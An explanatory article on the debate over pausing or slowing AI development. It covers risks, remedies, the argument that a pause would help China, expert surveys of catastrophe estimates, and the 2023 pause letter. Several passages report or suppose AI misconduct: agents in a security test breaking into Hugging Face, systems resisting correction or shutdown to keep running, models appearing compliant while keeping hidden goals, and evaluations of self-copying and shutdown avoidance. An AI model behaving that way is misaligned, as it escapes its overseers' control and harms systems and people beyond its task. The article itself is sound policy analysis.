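# Disagreement among technology leaders and experts over AI risk, and the argument that a pause would help China

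## The risks, the remedies and the argument about rivals

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, answer expert questions in science and law, and carry out increasingly long tasks on their own. Only a few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, make the most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models. The people who build and study these models disagree about which dangers are real, how likely each one is and what to do about them.

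Since 2023, some technology leaders and experts have asked the industry to slow down or pause. The most common reply is that a pause would let China take the lead. A related objection is that it would protect the companies already ahead. Many people on both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, runs Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, competes with it directly. Meta builds its own models, and Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims carefully, though the claims may still be true.

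### The risks in dispute

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an agreed list of dangers. Governments launched this review of the evidence at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, advised on it.

Loss of control is the most disputed risk. It means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people cannot reliably stop them. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimated that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across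 the whole internet.

Misuse means that a person uses a working model to cause harm. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI in cyberattacks, and Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

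AI may also concentrate power, since anyone with money or public office could use capable, obedient machines instead of persuading people to help. Amodei conceded part of this in an exchange that Fortune (2026) reported in August, saying he believed AI naturally tended to concentrate economic power.

Some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect employment and wages to fall. In the early data, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment but somewhat weaker demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

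AI also does harm now, such as biased decisions about who gets a job or a loan, and surveillance that software makes cheap. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in the 2025 International AI Safety Report but left them out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Anyone who thinks these problems are the most urgent will find little support in the 2026 edition because they are outside its scope.

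People who disagree about which AI risks are real partly disagree about what counts as evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November survey of the field, bases its assessment of catastrophic risks mainly on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement, because real-world exposure has been limited. Its entry on employment and education describes effects that are still emerging and build up over years. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, because governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

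### The remedies, from lightest to heaviest

Companies can restrain themselves without new laws. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, and nearly all of these commitments were voluntary. Anthropic went further around the start of December 2026 by introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The wait slightly slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A company can drop such a promise when it becomes expensive.

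Disclosure rules require developers to publish safety information but let them decide whether to release a model. Anthropic backed such laws in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noticed that the company also presents this record to investors as a compliance advantage.

Mandatory testing takes some of that decision away from the developer, because an outside body must examine the model. Under licensing, the developer also needs permission. Amodei has proposed compulsory audits with government backing. The researcher David Manheim suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration during a 2023 debate that the essayist Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Such an agency would approve small systems with little scrutiny and check frontier models for dangerous abilities, for instance by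 asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander commented that regulators of this type usually do stop bad things, but also a great many good ones.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside an AI company with access like its employees', confirm that the company has done so.

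A pause means stopping the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until a condition is met. People could keep using existing models. How useful a pause would be depends on its timing, and participants in the 2023 debate distinguished two kinds. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers would have the best models to study. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had a working regulator.

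The strictest remedy is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument for it is that testing is worthless if a system is clever enough to fool its examiners. A ban would be hard to maintain because training gets cheaper every year as chips and methods improve, so it would have to cover smaller and smaller computers to keep working.

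### Same risk, different remedy

Everyone in the 2023 debate hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. Nora Belrose argued that it would backfire because careless researchers would move to countries without a pause, labs operating legally would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety work would suffer without advanced models to experiment on. She also thought that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, was going fairly well, since developers had taught language models to refuse improper requests. Her critics answered that a model could learn to please the people with power over it while keeping other goals. Manheim came to believe that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little about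 values, which would mean that evidence could narrow it.

Companies are divided in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. A day earlier, OpenAI had said in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments should set the rules and no single lab should decide the pace. Each position suited the company that took it, because a freeze is easier for the company in the lead. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had just passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion, and had filed papers for a share sale. In September the media scholar Dave Karpf pressed the point about self-interest in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and concluded that the industry should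 not police itself.

People who fear different risks can also support the same remedy. Manheim was surprised to meet people who wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4, OpenAI's model of early 2023, because they thought it unsafe. He had associated that demand with concerns about lost jobs and copyright. An illustrator with those concerns and a researcher afraid of extinction can sign the same petition for a pause, but they would disagree about when to lift it, since proof that a model is safe would satisfy only the researcher.

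### The four premises

The pause-helps-China argument is the claim that slowing AI in the United States would let China take the lead, with results worse than the risks avoided. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a president who rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between the two countries. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A pause would bind American companies and not Chinese ones.
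2. China is close enough behind for the delay to cost the United States its lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the pause reduces.
4. The two countries could not reach an agreement that binds both and check that each keeps it.

The first premise is true by definition of any law that applies only in America. Whether Chinese developers would press on at full speed is an open question, and some observers doubt it. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, dismissed the "if we slow down, China won't" argument as a misunderstanding.

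The second premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose America's best models are *L* months ahead of China's, and America stops for *P* months while China continues at its usual speed. The remaining lead is *L* − *P*, so America falls behind only if *P* is greater than *L*. In 2023 Alexander gave the example of a two-year lead, which would allow a pause of just under two years. Pacing reduces the lead by less, since a year at half speed takes away only six months. The formula probably overstates the loss, because developers who learn from the leader's models have less to learn from when the leader stops. It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows *L* exactly, or how close the dangerous threshold is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip that Brookings replayed on its podcast, said China was "trailing substantially". If he is right, the United States could pause for some time and still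 be ahead.

The second premise is weak as an argument against the lighter remedies. Alexander made this case in another essay, which Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises. He estimated that the US had about a tenfold advantage in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. He thought export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips abroad, mattered far more because they could move the advantage anywhere from 1.7-fold to 30-fold. On those figures, selling China the chips could help it far more than testing rules would, so it is inconsistent to oppose the rules for fear of China while supporting the sales.

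The third premise weighs the added chance that China leads, multiplied by the harm that would do, against the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do. Two people who agree completely about China can still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand and the other puts it at one in five. The premise is somewhat stronger because a catastrophe would not be confined to the country that caused it. If America pauses and a less careful Chinese laboratory builds the same system a year later, the pause has removed little danger.

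Opinion on the fourth premise is mostly pessimistic. Anthropic says a pause would be meaningful only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had stopped. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations described this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

### A unilateral pause and a joint one

A pause can be unilateral, binding one company or country, or joint, binding its rivals as well. The case against a unilateral pause depends on all of the first three premises. The same reasoning applies between firms. In its June post, which Dawn quoted, Anthropic said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

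Under a joint pause, Chinese companies would stop too, so the first premise would be false and the argument would no longer give a reason to expect America to lose its lead. An opponent would have to rely on the fourth premise and argue that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat, making the pause unilateral in practice. That is a serious objection to relying on an agreement, but not a reason to avoid seeking one.

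A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a pause in training would still let China build chip factories. After some years, the two sides might resume training on equal terms, even though neither had cheated. This revives the second premise on different grounds. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the agreement covers, so it too depends on what the two governments could negotiate and check.

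Amodei's position on a pause depends on whether China would take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason counts against a pause that leaves those states free to continue. On 6 December, AsiaOne reported, he opposed a pause by the United States alone but supported a global one that included China. He rated the chances of Chinese agreement as "very low" and added "but we should try".

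Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is a comic dialogue about people who confuse a negotiated pause with a unilateral one. A Supporter proposes that America negotiate a transparent and enforceable pause with China. An Opponent replies that a unilateral pause would let China win. The Supporter explains that both countries would pause, and suggests better objections, that China might not agree or keep its word, or that the world might lose the benefits of AI. The Supporter has at least a partial answer to each: China is behind, so it has more to gain from a halt; each side could monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than inspectors have monitored nuclear sites; and existing chatbots would keep running. The Opponent ignores all this and keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. Alexander uses quotations as evidence that almost nobody wants one.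 The campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for an international treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so.

Several of his readers called the Opponent a straw man, but there are real examples in public debate. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a slower rate of AI progress and coordination abroad, and said explicitly that training would continue. House Speaker Mike Johnson nevertheless answered that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

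The same readers made a better criticism about what happens if China refuses to pause. America could then pause anyway or carry on, and one reader suspected from supporters' rhetoric that many of them would prefer to pause. Someone who believes the next few models could kill everyone does have a reason to stop whatever China does, and a few activists openly say that a unilateral pause would be better than none. Alexander's "almost nobody" fairly describes what the main campaigns ask for, but it is weaker evidence of what their members would accept. Supporters who want to answer the China objection have to say in advance what America should do if China refuses.

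The other common objection to a pause, which doesn't depend on foreign competition, is that it would keep today's leading companies in the lead. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to benefit themselves and burden competitors.

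## What surveys of experts find, and why experts differ

Assessing the third premise of the pause-helps-China argument requires some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. There are no past cases to count, so people on both sides turn to surveys of experts. Median estimates for this century range from 0.38% to 25% across surveys. Part of that range comes from differences in what the surveyors asked and whom they asked. The rest is real disagreement, which long debate between the two camps has barely reduced.

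### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). This standing group of experts includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The institute also puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on general subjects. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

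In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the estimates were 1% and 10%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the faster scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slower one.

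The difference between 2% and 10% does not measure the benefit of a deliberate slowdown. In the slow scenario, AI may have stalled because its methods stopped producing improvements, and the most dangerous systems may never arrive. A deliberate slowdown would delay the same systems, so its benefit would have to come from how people used the extra time.

Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

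MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, contains higher estimates still. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

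In the MIT study, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms. That threshold is comparable with LEAP's smaller disaster, but the two panels' estimates still appear to differ widely. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, because they give the event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it comes at all. The true gap is smaller, since one cyberattack could count under several of MIT's headings and some of the harms MIT includes have no price. MIT also reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians. Anyone who quotes "experts say 10%" from either study should explain what the 10% refers to.

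Experts also disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, which affects the best timing for a pause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would come before 2039.

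Those forecasts already look cautious. The same experts expected that, by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours on this measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Opinions had moved slowly since the previous summer. The share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century", like electricity, had grown from 38% to 53% in nine months.

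Experts expect AI to have large effects, and in two surveys more than half expected those effects to be positive. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and compared them with 1,013 AI experts, a sample size that eWeek reported. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public panel expected a positive effect. LEAP's public figure may be higher because people who volunteer for regular forecasting surveys are unusually comfortable with technology. Public opinion may also have changed in the two years between the surveys.

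### The 2023 survey behind the 5% figure

Most headlines about experts and extinction are based on an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It was conducted in October 2023 and covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

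The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. On a related question, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The experts in Pew's survey could therefore be optimistic and still think the risk serious.

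Grace's team had asked the same questions in 2022. Researchers then gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same odds for 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% even though the date had moved thirteen years closer, which suggests that for many of them the danger does not depend much on having time to prepare. But LEAP's forecasters, asked directly about slow and rapid progress in 2026, thought that speed mattered a great deal.

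The largest survey of AI researchers is now the one reported by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. It covers more than 4,000 researchers, whom the team at University College London contacted in summer 2024. The team wanted to know whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflect what researchers think. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat.

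This result is compatible with the 5% figure because the two teams measured different things. Karanam asked researchers an open question about what worries them, which picks up whatever comes to mind first, while Grace's team named extinction and asked how likely it was. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still write "disinformation" when asked for a concern, because disinformation is already happening.

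### How wording changes the number

Grace's team tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of the extinction question to random groups. One version covered extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance. Another covered only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture.

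Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. The combined forecast was 2047 when Grace's team asked about machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they asked about every occupation, even though an occupation is made of tasks. Some respondents named a year for a given probability and others a probability for a given year, and that difference alone changed the expected wait for human-level AI from 17 years to 34.

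The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites the most extreme case, an experiment on college graduates without specialist knowledge. Their estimates of existential risk from AI fell from about 5% to about one in 15 million when the questionnaire included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with small probabilities, and those who had thought most about AI risk gave higher numbers, so such examples might not have the same effect on them. Still, there is no good reason to treat the difference between 3% and 5% in two surveys as meaningful.

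LEAP had a subtler problem when it launched in 2025. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, and it reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI risk, pointed out the error, and the institute revised its report.

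### Who answers

Survey results depend more on who is asked than on how the questions are worded. In February 2026, 59 leaders of AI safety organisations and projects, who had attended a meeting on existential security, gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Half of them expected AGI by 2033, long before LEAP's median expert, although the two surveys defined it somewhat differently. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gave the obvious explanation that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and therefore less likely to become leaders in it.

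*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people outside the profession who attended a public event at Harvard. They answered a question adapted from the Grace survey, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so they were not a random sample.

A third comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast and debate threats to humanity. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was eight times that of the superforecasters. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. About 42% had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

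| Who answered | Outcome they estimated | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* |
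| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |

Even a broad sample can mislead if worried people are more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the 2023 survey from the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major funders of work on AI risk, had funded the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Her invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", she paid people to take part, and 95% of those who started finished, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

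Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not produce that figure. It is still unknown what the 85% who never replied would have said, though Grace found that some underrepresented groups, such as researchers who had studied in Asia, tended to give higher estimates. She criticized the University College London survey more strongly. It had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She was comparing a competitor's work with her own, but those are real weaknesses.

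### What researchers say about slowing down

Grace's team also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents chose a faster pace than a slower one.

The instructions told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a lead cannot explain why most of them declined a joint slowdown. The question did not measure support for a unilateral slowdown, which is presumably lower. The 35% who wanted less speed did not necessarily support a full stop.

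Respondents agreed far more about safety research. About 70% wanted society to prioritize it more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Severin Field found a similar pattern in a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon", but there was little consensus overall. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

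Researchers stated these preferences in Grace's survey before AI agents could complete hours of work alone, and some may have changed their minds since. Grace repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote her reply to critics.

LEAP's newer data cover what experts expect governments to do, rather than what experts want. In mid-2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count as such a restriction under LEAP's rules because both models had already been released.

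### Why argument has not settled the question

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts disagree about AI risk mainly because they have not heard each other's case. It brought together 22 people, with subject experts in the concerned group and mostly superforecasters in the sceptical group, for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

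The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, concluded that access to information could not explain the disagreement, because the participants had received so much of it. The researchers took a similar view in their journal paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), which they subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The study shows that these two groups were stubborn, but with only 22 participants it is weaker evidence about experts in general.

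The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds ("cruxes"). One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has some bearing on this crux, though entering another company's computers is easier than surviving a determined attempt to switch the system off.

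The groups differed mostly over when AI might cause serious harm. When asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% and the concerned group 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an 80,000 Hours article based on an interview with Ezra Karger of the institute, points out that many sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The difference in timing matters a great deal to the pause debate, because someone who expects trouble in three hundred years can take warnings about AI seriously and still have no reason to stop training models now.

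Track records so far do not show which side to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 of the 2022 forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This counts against the sceptics' forecasts of AI capabilities, but it does not show how likely AI is to kill people.

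Field's survey points to a difference in how people imagine AI, with respondents falling into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can control and turn off if it misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale, average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 3.57 among industry staff, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

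He also found that sceptics knew less about the theory of AI safety. Only 21% of respondents were familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% believed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

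That explanation is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and found no clear change in their views. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration read and argued for far longer, and their views didn't clearly change either. Field's sample was also small. About 10% of the people he invited took part, including no more than about ten safety researchers.

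Some of his respondents' comments are more revealing than the correlations. One objected that a warning extended a trend line as if it could never flatten. Another, asked what was implausible about the text, complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while "enemy nations" overtook it. The second respondent was objecting to a remedy, which has no bearing on whether the danger is real. People who dislike an argument's conclusion may reject its premises for that reason.

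A forecast of catastrophe usually depends on several things happening in turn: somebody builds a very capable system, it has harmful aims, people fail to stop it, and the damage is permanent. Moderate differences about each step can also produce the enormous differences in the published totals. A person who gives each of these four steps a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, ends up at about 6%. At 90% per step the total is 66%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. LEAP's forecasters disagreed in particular about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before a larger one occurred, which is one such step. Many experts are also unsure of their own answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts is disagreement between experts, and the other half is each expert's own uncertainty.

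### Four positions on the danger

Public argument usually starts from one of four positions, each with well-known defenders.

**Catastrophe is a serious possibility.** Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made modern AI possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Such estimates are often called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50%, though he told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Bengio also has a project to promote, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops what he considers a safer kind of AI.

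They argue that AI could resist human control without hating people. Developers train AI systems to achieve goals, but they cannot yet specify those goals exactly or check reliably what a system has learned. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable system has a reason to resist correction. If it also plans and persuades better than its supervisors, they may not notice the resistance in time. Bengio's fear concerns future systems, and 51% of Field's respondents shared part of it, expecting drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

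**Current methods will not lead there.** Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, puts p(doom) at practically zero and calls language models a dead end. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025 and then founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that they are a dead end.

LeCun argues that a language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and that each step carries some risk of making the answer wrong. If the risk is *e* per step, the chance of still being right after *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk, that is 37% after a hundred steps and below 1% after five hundred. He also thinks such a system lacks a model of the physical world and cannot really plan. He adds that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into a machine's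 objectives.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never goes back to fix one. Models now check and correct their work, and they finish three-hour programming tasks four times out of five, which they could not do if they drifted in the way LeCun describes. Many of Field's respondents still shared his doubt, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI. If he is right, the danger is further away, but it would not disappear, because LeCun himself is trying to build human-level AI by another route. His argument also doesn't cover criminals who use today's models.

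**AI is a normal technology.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products, and both from the slow process of changing how people and institutions work. Factory owners needed decades to benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to take even longer to hand over important decisions to AI. They also argue that a system that pursued its instructions in a harmful way would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They therefore favor work on resilience, such as better software security, and oppose limits on who may build models because they think these would concentrate power.

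If they are right, a pause is mostly unnecessary, but there is also much less reason to fear China. A country whose best model is six months behind could gain more from AI than the leader if it puts AI to use faster. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, which adopt their own products immediately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a developer's test, so the caution of hospitals and the procurement rules of banks could not have slowed them down.

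**Present harms deserve the attention.** Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models. They argue that companies are already harming identifiable people through biased decisions, surveillance, badly paid data work and the use of writers' and artists' work without consent. They also argue that talk of superintelligence helps sell the products by making them sound more powerful than they are, and that it shifts responsibility from the companies that deploy a system to the system itself.

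Researchers largely share the concern about harms that have already begun. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71% said the same of AI that worsens economic inequality. Many of the same respondents also put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%, so they were concerned about both present harms and extinction. The surveys don't show whether legislators can address both.

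People who hold this position also favour different remedies. Pausing the training of larger models would not stop a biased hiring program from running, which is partly why Gebru and Bender criticised the 2023 letter in favour of a pause.

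## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The letter that Gebru and Bender criticised was the first call for a pause to get worldwide attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Within ten days, opponents had made most of the objections that people still raise against slowing down, including that a pause would help China.

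### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Research on smaller systems could continue, and people could keep using products already on sale.

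The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, so that any system that followed the rules was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted developers to help governments set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, label AI-generated content and make companies liable for harm. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the government measures would take longer than six months, but it hoped a pause would create the political will for them.

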